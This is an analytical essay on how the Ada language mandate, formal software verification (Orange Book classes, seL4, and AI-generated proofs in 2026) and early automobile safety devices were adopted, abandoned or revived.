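There is some evidence that Ada programs contain fewer errors. The National Research Council gave most weight to a 1995 study by Zeigler, who compared Ada and C within one project that had more than a million lines in each language. The Ada code had 0.10 defects per thousand lines and the C code 0.68. Ada needed about 16 per cent more lines for the same feature, but Zeigler still found 5.9 times as many defects per feature in C. At a NASA laboratory, Ada programs had less than half the defect rate of programs in Fortran, an older language. Boeing, however, used Ada for 70 per cent of the new code on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and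 how many problems it had.

The council warned that the data were patchy and that perhaps only the good projects had collected or reported any, which would be survivorship bias in the evidence for Ada itself. Zeigler and the NASA researchers both concluded that factors such as design, testing and code reading mattered more than the language.

### From memorandum to act of Congress

In June 1983 Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told the armed services to follow a new draft policy at once. The draft, the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983), would make Ada the "single, common" language for software critical to military missions. The rule would apply to programmes entering advanced development from January 1984 and to those entering full-scale engineering from July 1984.

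The department never finalized the draft, and the tools for Ada were not ready. GAO found that until November 1988, programmers had no tools for using Ada on the Navy's own standard computers, which it used on ships and aircraft. The Navy therefore did not ask its managers to justify using another language. Across all the services, many new contracts still specified other languages, and systems in Ada remained a minority.

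The Department of Defense responded with a broader rule. Its Directive 3405.1, *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), made Ada the single language for intelligence, command and control, and weapons. Programmers also had to use Ada for everything else unless another approved language would be cheaper over the life of the system. The ten approved languages included Ada, Fortran, Cobol and Pascal, but not C. Managers who wanted an exception had to apply for a separate waiver for each system or subsystem, with an analysis of lifetime costs and risks. Ready-made commercial software was exempt if the department did not modify or maintain it.

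Congress then put the requirement into law. GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) reports that committee members believed too many systems still used other languages and that this was delaying the savings. Section 8092 of Public Law 101-511, the defence appropriations act for 1991, therefore required that from June 1991 all the department's software be written in Ada "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. The law changed little, as the department said it reinforced existing policy, and the Army and Air Force thought their rules already complied. Only the Navy extended its rule, to cover information systems as well as weapons. The services still disagreed about when a programme needed a waiver. One rule required a waiver for any code in another language, and another required one only when such code exceeded a certain share of the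 total.

### What 31 waivers reveal

In 1994 Hook and colleagues asked the managers of large military programmes which languages their software used. Ada was the most common language in weapons and other mission-critical systems, with 49.7 million lines, or 33 per cent of the code in third-generation languages (general-purpose languages such as Ada, C and Fortran). C came second with 32.5 million lines, or 22 per cent. Ada's share falls to just over a quarter of all the mission-critical code in the survey if machine code, assembly language and specialised tools are included.

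These shares cover all the code then in use or under development, including code from before the requirement, so they do not measure compliance directly. The survey also left out research laboratories, highly classified systems and cheaper programmes. But C had never been an approved language, so a new system in C needed a waiver if the department was going to maintain it. The National Research Council learned that the services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992: 14 each by the Navy and Air Force, and three by the Army.

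Some people in Washington apparently looked only at the waivers and concluded that almost everyone was complying. *Ada and the Mandate* (Hagerty, 1992), a message to an internet discussion group, describes a conversation with a congressional aide who claimed to have drafted the law. The aide said the department pointed to the small number of requests, which suggested universal compliance. Hagerty replied that commands might simply be using other languages without asking. The aide agreed that this was possible, but said Congress could act only on documented cases. This account is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the department's version, but the council later reached the same conclusion on better evidence.

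The council reasoned that officials approved most waiver requests, so few approvals meant few requests. Yet two thirds of the mission-critical code in third-generation languages was not in Ada. Even allowing for old code and exempt products, far more than a few projects a year should have needed a waiver. The council also heard testimony from people in the department, and concluded that many projects had "ignored or manipulated" the waiver policy. As with Wald's aircraft, the records covered only some of the cases, here the managers who had asked for a waiver, and the survey of code gave a rough idea of the rest.

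The department could not have checked compliance from its own records, because it had no complete list of projects. In October 1987 GAO started with 123 projects that were using Ada or planned to. By the following March it had learned of 75 more, and it limited its study to 100. Of these, 87 were still in planning or development. Most of the 13 completed projects were studies of Ada or tools for using it, not working military systems.

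Some managers did not request waivers because they feared that asking would reflect badly on them, and a number of these used Ada where it was a poor choice. Ignoring the rule also carried little risk. According to Hagerty, the act of Congress had no penalties. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* reported in 1996 that Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the policy, consistently supported it, but that neither he nor any other Pentagon official cracked down on developers without waivers. The council doubted that the offices in charge had the expertise to judge all the requests that full compliance would have brought.

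One apparent success of the policy was the fall in the number of programming languages. Hook and colleagues found 37 in major systems, compared with a supposed 450 in the 1970s, and credited the services with considerable progress. But the earlier figure was a guess that included dialects, and the survey did not cover every system. The National Research Council also found it hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the policy, since the second most common language had spread without approval. The computer industry was settling on fewer types of machine and fewer languages regardless of the policy.

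### Why Ada stayed in a niche

The department had hoped that programmers everywhere would use Ada. According to a 1996 estimate, it accounted for only about 2 per cent of computer applications in the United States, and fewer than 5 per cent of professional programmers used it. The National Research Council also found more than 1,000 references to programming languages and tools in job advertisements in two newspapers. Fewer than 3 per cent were to Ada, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23 per cent.

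Poor timing accounted for much of the harm to Ada's adoption. Ada was harder than C to translate into machine instructions, and good compilers did not appear until several years after 1980. The early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in something else. When better compilers arrived, including a free one in the 1990s, those organisations were unwilling to reconsider it. Requiring a method before its tools are ready can therefore harm its later prospects, because people continue to judge it by its early, poor tools.

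Few students learned Ada. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 colleges and universities with computer science courses found that 285 taught it, and only 6 of the 53 leading American programmes did. The number of institutions offering an Ada course rose by 47 per cent in under three years, but from a low base. Employers could not easily find Ada programmers, and programmers who wanted the option of leaving the defence industry had good reason to learn C++ or Java instead.

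Meanwhile the commercial software market grew so fast that the department, though still a large buyer, was no longer a dominant one. Typical systems relied more and more on ready-made products, such as databases and window systems, which other programs control through an interface. Vendors usually supplied the interface for C first. An Ada version could follow months or years later and often cost more. A manager who thought Ada was the better language might therefore still choose C for a payroll or logistics system.

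From 1982 to 1988 the department provided about $201 million to three organisations that promoted Ada or better software methods, according to GAO, and the services spent or planned to spend about $190 million on studies, demonstrations and tools. But the department was Ada's only sponsor. It directed the tools at its own contractors, and for a time export controls restricted the technology. The publicity was so military in tone that it may have put off university researchers, who had helped other languages spread.

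Ada did better in fields with needs like the military's. Boeing chose it in 1985 as the preferred language for its airliners, after consulting its suppliers, and makers of medical instruments and industrial control systems also used it. These users had to build much of their software themselves and could not tolerate failures, so they valued Ada's checks more and were less hindered by the shortage of ready-made products.

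### The council's advice and the Pentagon's decision

The National Research Council judged Ada 95, a revised version of the language, technically superior to C, C++ and Java for real-time critical systems, where a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Java had many of the same checks against errors, but its memory management could cause unpredictable delays. Ada also had better ways to keep an urgent task from waiting indefinitely for a less urgent one.

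The council therefore recommended keeping the requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control, electronic warfare and battle management, and dropping it for everything else. It also considered dropping the requirement entirely, as the Aerospace Industries Association proposed. The association's member companies had seen fewer errors with Ada, but some of their projects had suffered from poor tools, and the association wanted developers to be free to choose a language. The council replied that the department bought systems one at a time and focused mainly on the cost of each. Bidders could then offer cheap but fragile software, and many programme managers lacked the knowledge to reject it.

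The National Research Council made this advice conditional on the department spending about $15 million a year on support for Ada, and said it should otherwise drop the requirement entirely. The department had spent $10 million in fiscal year 1994 and planned to spend nothing in 1998. Two members of the committee worked for companies that sold Ada products, so the request for money calls for some caution. However, some Ada vendors disliked the report, and one executive called it a publicity disaster for Ada.

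In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) announced on 29 April 1997 that the department would immediately end the requirement for all software, including weapons software. Project managers were to choose a language by weighing costs, risks and the need to work with other systems. They had to include Ada among the candidates but did not need a waiver to reject it. In *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, Brown (1997) explained that revising a directive could take months, so officials often used memoranda to change a policy in the meantime.

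Paige wrote that he had carefully considered the council's report, but he rejected its main recommendation. Since the department did not provide the money either, the result was close to the council's second choice. The Ada Joint Program Office, which had managed the language since 1980 and by then cost about $4 million a year, was to close in late September 1998, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*. An association of Ada vendors took over much of its work, including compiler testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee had objected to the lack of funding. Anthony Valletta, the acting assistant secretary, told Congress that Ada was "a commercial success" that no longer needed government projects. This overstated Ada's success, since it had only about 2 per cent of applications, but Valletta correctly predicted that the military would go on using it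 in weapons.

### Ada and SPARK in 2025 and 2026

Ada is still in use, and so is SPARK, a subset of the language that lets programmers prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors. Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (June 2025) carried an announcement that the chip maker NVIDIA had chosen both for parts of DRIVE OS, its operating system for self-driving vehicles. NVIDIA and AdaCore, a company that sells tools for Ada and SPARK, then published their development process for other firms in the car industry to follow.

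AdaCore (2026) reported in July a "significant increase" in the number of American aerospace and defence programmes choosing its tools, for uses including flight control, drones, satellites and ground-based command systems. The company gave no totals, and it combined Ada and SPARK with Rust, a newer language that also prevents many memory errors. It also promoted a survey of more than 500 people who make decisions about embedded software, in which Ada projects were four times as likely as C projects to finish ahead of schedule. Firms that choose Ada may differ from the rest in experience or budget, so the language may not be the cause.

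Interest outside the industry has also grown. In January 2026 AdaCore reported that Ada had entered the top ten of the PYPL index, which ranks languages by how often people search the web for tutorials, not by how much code is in use. None of these figures can be compared with the 1994 survey, but they show that Ada has survived for nearly thirty years without the requirement, mostly in the kind of work where it was already strong.

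### A rule, a language or a set of ideas

Ada's place among the five outcomes depends on what counts as the method. If the method was the rule that military programmers must use Ada, it was abandoned after 14 years, even though a directive and an act of Congress had supported it, and many of the people it bound had never followed it. If the method was the language, it is in niche use. If it was the ideas behind the language, the outcome is better still.

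Those ideas include checking positions in a list, keeping different types of data apart and preventing a program from using memory it has already given up. By 1997 the fast-spreading language Java had many of these protections. In a keynote talk at a computer security conference, Wallach (2026) called Rust the memory-safe language "of choice" for systems programming, which covers operating systems and other low-level software. Wallach also said that rewriting all existing C and C++ in the safe form of Rust would eliminate several classes of error, including the overwriting of neighbouring memory. AdaCore notes in its announcement that American security agencies now urge defence suppliers to move away from languages without such protections. The government again favours safer languages, but this time it recommends a property that several languages share. The checks are standard in much other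 programming, but their adoption in systems programming is still unsettled because so much C and C++ remains in use.

| What the list counts | Position in 1991 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that military programmers must use Ada | Required by law, often ignored | Abandoned |
| The language Ada | Niche use | Niche use |
| Built-in checks on types, list positions and memory | Open | Standard in much application software, open in systems software |

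Ada was not the only reason the ideas spread. Its designers set out to use existing knowledge about programming languages, so some of the ideas were older, and Rust might have had similar protections without Ada. Someone who counts the ideas as a success should therefore date them from their first workable use rather than from 1980.

The choice also affects whether Ada is an example of late adoption. Military projects were using the language within a decade of the 1980 standard, so its niche use in defence was not late. Its use in cars was late, if one company choosing Ada counts as adoption there. In its review of 2025, AdaCore quoted an article suggesting that Ada was "so far ahead" of its time that people had taken almost half a century to realise it. Such praise may partly reflect the hindsight that Denrell described.

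An advocate can accurately cite the ideas behind Ada as a precedent, while a sceptic can just as accurately cite the rule requiring it as a counterexample. To prevent this, whoever compiles a list of proposals has to decide what counts as one method before looking up the outcomes. Entering all three versions of Ada separately would also count one history three times.

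## Formal verification from the Orange Book to AI-written proofs

SPARK's proofs are one form of formal verification, which computer scientists have worked on since the late 1960s. In the 1980s the US government tried to create a market for it and largely failed. A historian writing in 1990 could reasonably have listed the method as abandoned. By late 2026 AI systems were writing proofs about widely used software, millions of lines at a time.

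### A proof about one line of code

Suppose a program looks up a name in a sorted list. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. If the remaining part runs from position *low* to position *high*, the obvious way to find the middle is:

*middle* = (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down

The specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, could be that *middle* is never below *low* or above *high*. A tester can try only some pairs of positions, because there are more than 10³⁸ possible pairs when each position is stored as a 64-bit number. A proof covers every pair. Since *low* is no greater than *high*, their sum lies between twice *low* and twice *high*, so half the sum lies between *low* and *high*.

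That proof holds for ordinary arithmetic but fails on some computers. A machine that stores positions in eight bits can count only to 255 before starting again at 0. If *low* is 200 and *high* is 250, their sum becomes 194 instead of 450, and the program looks at position 97. Programmers avoid the error by writing *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2. The difference never exceeds 255, and adding half of it to *low* cannot go past *high*, so the new line meets the specification even on the eight-bit machine.

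A proof about software is therefore only as good as its model of the machine and its specification. Code that always chose *low* as the middle would also meet this specification, but the program would lose the benefit of halving the list. For real programs, people write the proof in a formal language, and software called a proof checker confirms every step.

### The government's classes of secure computer

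The American armed forces became interested in such proofs because of time-sharing, which from the 1960s let several people use one computer at once. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran ordinary cargo and passenger flights but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one computer that people without security clearance could also use.

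Experts advised in 1970 that no existing system could do this safely. In 1972 a second panel put the cost of managing without secure shared computers at $100 million a year. It recommended what its sponsor, the Air Force officer Roger Schell, called a security kernel, a small core program that checks every attempt to read or write data. If the kernel was simple enough to analyse completely, nobody would need to trust the rest of the software.

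The Department of Defense first paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to rate products that computer companies developed for the general market, and set up a centre for this within the National Security Agency. The centre published its criteria in August 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book. The table gives the main addition at each class and the number of evaluations the centre completed.

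| Class | What the class added | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can protect their files from each other | 1 |
| C2 | The system keeps a record of users' actions and clears old data from reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "secret", which users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
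| A1 | A mathematical proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Systems rated B1 or higher enforced the labels. Users with a secret clearance could not read top-secret files, and no ordinary program could copy secret data into a file open to people with a lower clearance.

At A1, engineers had to prove that the design obeyed these rules, but not that the code matched the design. A planned class A2 would also have required a proof of the code. It appeared in three drafts, but the published book had only a section on what might lie "beyond A1".

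Code proofs were too slow to require. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) cites an estimate from one early project that a highly trained specialist could verify 2 to 6 lines of code per working day. At that rate, one specialist would need about 7 to 20 years to verify a 10,000-line kernel, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

Researchers disagreed about whether it was worth proving only the design correct. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built software for proving theorems, called this practice a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team could write the code while another proved things about a specification that the code did not follow. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought that proving a whole system was unrealistic, because the product would change several times before the proof was finished. He also argued that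 proofs were most useful for exposing design flaws. Boyer and Moore's worry was realistic, because on one early project at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, the programmers got so far ahead that the mathematicians ended up writing the specification from the finished code.

### Seventy-six evaluations

The centre completed 76 evaluations, but only 15 were at B2 or above, and some of those were repeats. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications computer and the first system to reach A1, was evaluated several times in the 1990s as new versions appeared. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had one product evaluated at B2 twice.

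The scheme's designers called B1 "training wheels" and expected companies to move on soon to the higher classes. By the late 1980s so few had done so that the centre adopted a smaller goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This requirement worked better than the one for Ada, mainly because most companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could hardly buy one that did not comply.

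The table of evaluations includes only survivors, since it leaves out every project that a company cancelled before completion. Lipner reports that in May 1982 Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, named four examples of systems that might reach A1: SCOMP, two other secure operating systems called KVM and KSOS, and the communications processors of an Air Force programme. Of these, only SCOMP had completed an evaluation at B2 or above by 1990. Four cases are too few to give a rate, but Schell chose them before anyone knew the outcome.

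### The project that Digital Equipment cancelled

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s developing a security kernel for its VAX machines. A feasibility study in 1982 was favourable, a research prototype was running by 1984, and full trials with outside users began in late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. The engineers never finished the main formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. They were still confident that the product could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

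The manager responsible was Steven Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote his explanation that cancelling was "a better business decision" than selling an unprofitable product. By then the VAX model that the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The kernel also did not support Ethernet, and customers were moving from shared computers to individual workstations. Export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to close allies. Digital had plans to deal with the technical problems but doubted that sales would ever repay the cost. Some people on the project thought there were enough buyers.

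Honeywell had sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP machines and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over B3. The company therefore stopped its formal work and aimed for B3.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took years, so secure products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Buyers chose cheaper, newer products, and the low sales raised the unit cost further. The government made this worse by asking for strong security in its tenders and then waiving or weakening the requirement, much as it did with Ada.

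A few projects did reach the top class. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military data network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Its developers had learned from the failures of separate teams, so they taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and the code. They still had to write and prove each specification about three times before it was right.

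Buyers were also rejecting more than the proofs, because a proof under the Orange Book came only with a system built around military secrecy labels. Banks had no such labels and worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about disclosure. Even in the military, the Naval Research Laboratory found in an experiment that an email system built on the standard model of the secrecy rules was almost unusable. Officials in Britain and elsewhere in Europe saw tying proofs to particular features as a flaw, because a simple product could not earn a high rating however good the evidence for it. Their own schemes separated features and evidence, and the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book largely followed them.

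Lipner finds it hard to call the scheme "anything but failure" if its aim was to produce a rich supply of highly secure systems with enforced labels. It has a stronger claim to success at the lower classes, since C2 features are now common, although companies might have added them anyway. He concludes that the scheme seems to have done more harm than good, partly because it led researchers into "blind alleys" such as formal models of the labelling rules.

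Lipner wrote a report on the Airlift Command's problem in 1971, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, and later ended Digital's attempt to build a product that met the book's top class. He is well informed, but he also has a personal reason to think that the market could never have supported such products.

His judgement on enforced labels already needs revising. He wrote that systems such as SE Linux, a version of the Linux operating system with built-in rules that users cannot override, seemed to be used only for some specialised national security work. But Android 5.0, which Google released in late 2014, enforces SE Linux rules throughout the phone to contain faulty or hostile apps rather than to protect military secrets.

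### Whether there was anything to abandon

In 1996 Tony Hoare, one of the founders of formal verification, asked how software had become so reliable without proof. He credited good management, thorough testing, the repair of faults that users reported, and programming habits that came partly from research on proof. By this account, other methods had superseded formal verification for most purposes before it came into wide use.

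*There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), an issue of software writer Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, answers a reader who asked whether a long "winter" in formal methods was about to end. The word comes from the "AI winters", periods when industry suddenly lost interest in AI. Wayne argues that nothing similar happened to formal methods, because industry had never been interested in them. Investment was marginal before 1996 and did not fall much afterwards.

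Wayne's explanation is that companies compare methods by how much correctness they get for the money. Formal verification could bring a program closer to perfection than any other method, but testing, code review and safer languages gave most of the benefit at a much lower cost. The first widely known success of the B notation, a formal language for designing software, was the control software for Line 14 of the Paris metro. It took six years, 115,000 lines of B and two separate translators from B into Ada.

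The Orange Book's history supports the argument about cost but counts against the claim that industry was never interested. Digital worked on its kernel for years, and conference papers from the 1980s contain hints that several other companies were developing systems at B2 or above. Their interest depended on an expected government market and ended when that market disappeared.

Much of the evidence on why formal verification stayed rare comes from its own specialists. In 2016 Jeffrey Voas and Kim Schaffer asked a panel of experts what had become of formal methods for security. Cliff Jones and Martyn Thomas, veterans of the field, have collected British attempts to use such methods, some of which did not fully succeed. Specialists can explain the difficulties in detail, but they are survivors, and engineers who tried formal verification once and gave up are less likely to be on such a panel.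 This bias would normally make the accounts too hopeful, so Wayne's pessimism deserves some extra weight. In 2021 he expected steady growth but firmly believed that the use of formal methods would "never be widespread".

### The seL4 kernel and DARPA's vehicles

The Orange Book had left the proof of code for the future. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported one for an operating system kernel, a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its abstract specification. The seL4 project's white paper describes it as the first such proof for any operating system kernel.

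seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the most basic functions in the privileged core of the system. Its developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics. Software translated the prototype automatically into the language of a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks them. Operating system engineers could meanwhile run ordinary programs on the prototype and improve the design. Others wrote a more abstract specification of what each operation should achieve.

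The engineers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because the Haskell version needed a large body of supporting code and could not guarantee quick responses. The proof shows that the C code can do only what the detailed specification permits, and that the detailed specification permits only what the abstract one allows.

The verification took about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code, or about two lines per person per working day. That is no faster than the estimate from the early 1980s, though the comparison is rough because the proofs established different things. Formal verification had become much more capable in 25 years, but it was still extremely labor-intensive.

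*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) extended the earlier work on seL4 to the compiled program, so that nobody had to trust the compiler. It also proved that seL4 can keep programs isolated, using noninterference, the requirement that one group's actions have no effect on what another group can see. Researchers had proposed noninterference in the 1980s as an alternative to the security model behind the Orange Book. At least some research from that period was therefore useful about thirty years later, even though the products of the time had disappeared.

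By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. The researchers still assumed that the hardware, start-up code, cache management and some hand-written machine-level code were correct. They had verified versions for ARM processors, but not for the x86 processors in most personal computers.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried the approach on vehicles in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. Researchers used verified components to rebuild the software of a small quadcopter and of the Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. DARPA then hired a red team, hackers who attack a system to test it. The team had the quadcopter's source code and several weeks, but found no way to take control. On the helicopter, which used seL4, the attackers started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, but could not reach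 the flight controls from there.

These tests were harder than those most security products face, but they show only that particular attackers failed in a limited time. The researchers had also redesigned the vehicles' software to keep its parts separate, so the proofs may not be the only reason the attacks failed.

### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026 the effort needed to write proofs fell sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. The proofs were 375 times as long as all the proofs and specifications for seL4 in 2014, and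 Anthropic says the work took a few weeks.

OSS-Fuzz uses fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements that a program will not crash on any input up to a certain size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, making a memory error or failing a check its programmers built in. The proofs apply to compiled programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory.

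The guarantees do not cover code that the tests never run, or concurrent programs. An image library that returned the wrong picture without crashing could pass unless its test checked the result. In some cases Claude found and fixed bugs first, so the proof applies only to the fixed version. The 123 libraries are only the successes, although Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets it could not prove.

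Other groups soon removed some of these limits. Eight days after Anthropic's post, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the complete behaviour of an x86 program running under Linux. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. The developers combined advanced AI models with guidance from human experts.

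In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved properties of the library behind the messaging service Signal. The system, built at Google DeepMind, has one AI agent that writes specifications with human guidance and a team of agents that search for proofs. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. One of the proven properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified compiled code.

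In 2021, Wayne used a phone messaging app as an example of why most companies would not pay for perfection, since users might prefer an app that crashed once a week but ran three times as fast. The example still works for crashes, but it works less well for secrecy, because a single flaw can expose everyone's messages.

AI has also raised the demand for proofs. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI writes and need some other assurance that it is correct. In Wayne's terms, formal verification now costs companies less and gives them more of something they want.

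A proof that is easy to produce still needs a good specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells verification services, but the one-line program above is weak in both places. In the Signal project, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, more than twice the amount of code in seL4.

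Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries that there is now too much "formally verified software" for anyone to examine closely. When verified systems were rare, other researchers studied each one in detail and built on it, and they still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount by perhaps a thousand. He wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to state which properties they have proved.

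Keles nevertheless thinks AI has already made the method mainstream. He cites a growing number of start-ups, a few large projects and the enthusiasm of prominent developers, and Gavran adds a rise in internet searches. All of this shows attention to the method, and some of it shows use, but regular use by ordinary software companies would be a much stricter test. The projects of October and November 2026 are demonstrations by AI laboratories and security firms.

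### When "abandoned" is the wrong word

In 1990, when formal verification was about twenty years old, "niche use" would have been a more accurate description of its status than "abandoned", and whether it would be adopted more widely was still an open question. There were good reasons to call it abandoned, since Digital had cancelled its kernel, customers had shown little interest in the top classes, and the government was promoting C2 instead. But Blacker was a year away from its A1 rating, work on the Paris metro was about to begin, and university research continued.

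By 2010 formal verification's niche was easier to see. Trains in Paris were running on verified software, the seL4 proof was complete, and Microsoft had used automated proof tools on the drivers that connect Windows to hardware. In 2026 the method is still niche, but its use is growing fast. It could become standard for some kinds of software within a few years, or its spread could stop where good specifications become too hard to write.

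The A1 rating, in contrast, is gone. The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book, and in 2014 the American scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost. Digital's kernel is not coming back either. Someone who recorded the end of the rating or the product as the end of formal verification would have been wrong, but the mistake took decades to become obvious.

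Such mistakes matter when anyone calculates an adoption rate, because the usual methods treat abandonment as final. If people later revive and adopt a share *r* of the methods they had given up, the true rate is:

eventual adoption rate = share adopted + *r* × share abandoned

Suppose people have adopted 20 of 100 methods and abandoned the other 80. If they later adopt one in twenty of the abandoned methods, the adoption rate rises from 20 to 24 per cent. If they adopt one in four, it rises to 40 per cent. The more abandoned methods a list contains, the more its adoption rate depends on *r*, the share of them that are later adopted.

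Formal verification cannot be used to estimate *r*, because it was chosen for its revival. A fair estimate would require listing the methods that people had abandoned by some date, such as 1990, and checking the status of each one today.

Until someone makes that list, the best guide is the reason each method was abandoned. Customers avoided A1 systems largely because proofs made them expensive and late, and AI has now made proofs far cheaper. The problem with the Navy's experiment was that people could hardly use email under the secrecy rules, and cheaper proofs would not have fixed that. A record of abandoned methods should therefore give the date and reason for each, so that people can reconsider the ones that were too expensive whenever the cost falls.

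## Safety measures that were reversed, failed in tests or were replaced

Cost deterred customers from buying A1 computers, but people have dropped other safety methods for different reasons. American official documents record four cases in detail: a seat belt device that motorists hated, a fuel additive that failed in a staged plane crash, a type of seat belt that airbags replaced, and a rule on table saws that regulators proposed and then withdrew. The four cases were hand-picked, one for each way of failing, so they don't show how common each way is.

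### Cars that would not start

From January 1968 every new car in the United States had to have seat belts, but few people wore them. In cars from model years 1968 to 1971, observers saw 9 to 16 per cent of drivers wearing a lap belt alone and 1 to 6 per cent wearing lap and shoulder belts, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards for cars, wanted devices that protect people automatically, without any effort on their part. These were not ready, so from 15 August 1973 it required a stopgap, the starter interlock, on all new cars without automatic protection.

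The engine would start only if the driver and any front passenger first sat down and then fastened their belts, or at least pulled them out. The order mattered because drivers had learned to silence an earlier buzzer permanently by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

The interlock raised belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found that 59 per cent of drivers wore belts in 1974 cars with interlocks, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars with buzzers and 23 per cent in 1972 cars with no reminder. A separate NHTSA survey of 19 cities found belt use of 67 per cent in 1974 cars and 28 per cent in 1973 cars. The gains then shrank as motorists disconnected the device or found ways round it.

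NHTSA had some warning of this. The Transportation Research Board found only one study of interlocks that the agency had paid for before requiring them, a trial with rental cars. A third of the drivers, whether they had a buzzer or an interlock, said they would disconnect it in their own car. Interlocks also stopped people from idling the engine or driving slowly along a driveway without a belt. Complaints reached Congress. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported that the House of Representatives "overwhelmingly" passed a bill against interlocks sponsored by Louis Wyman of New Hampshire.

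The ban on requiring interlocks became law on 27 October 1974, just over 14 months after the requirement took effect. Section 109 of U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) barred federal standards from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply. It also barred them from requiring or accepting any buzzer that sounds outside the first eight seconds after the driver turns the key. The act restricted only federal standards, so carmakers could still have fitted interlocks voluntarily, although the Transportation Research Board writes in one place that Congress prohibited interlocks in cars. Congress rewrote the provision in 2012, as the U.S. Code (2013) records, but regulators still cannot require interlocks.

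The interlock roughly doubled belt use but was required for only 14 months. NHTSA replaced it with a warning light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In 1976 the agency tested this reminder on drivers leaving Phoenix airport in rental cars. It found that 13.1 per cent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts with the reminder and 12.8 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. The short reminder was still the legal standard in 2004, after at least 29 years.

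A milder form of the idea returned in the 2000 model year, when Ford began fitting some cars with a seat belt chime that no law required. The chime resumed after about a minute if the driver was still unbelted, and repeated for up to five minutes.

### A fuel that was meant not to burn

When a crash tears open an aircraft's wing, the air rushing past breaks the spilled fuel into a fine mist that a spark or a hot engine can ignite. *Antimisting Fuel Research and Development for Commercial Aircraft* (Yaffee, 1986), a summary report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that fires after otherwise survivable crashes killed 135 people a year worldwide. An advisory committee had concluded in 1978 that anti-misting fuel could reduce the danger more than any other measure.

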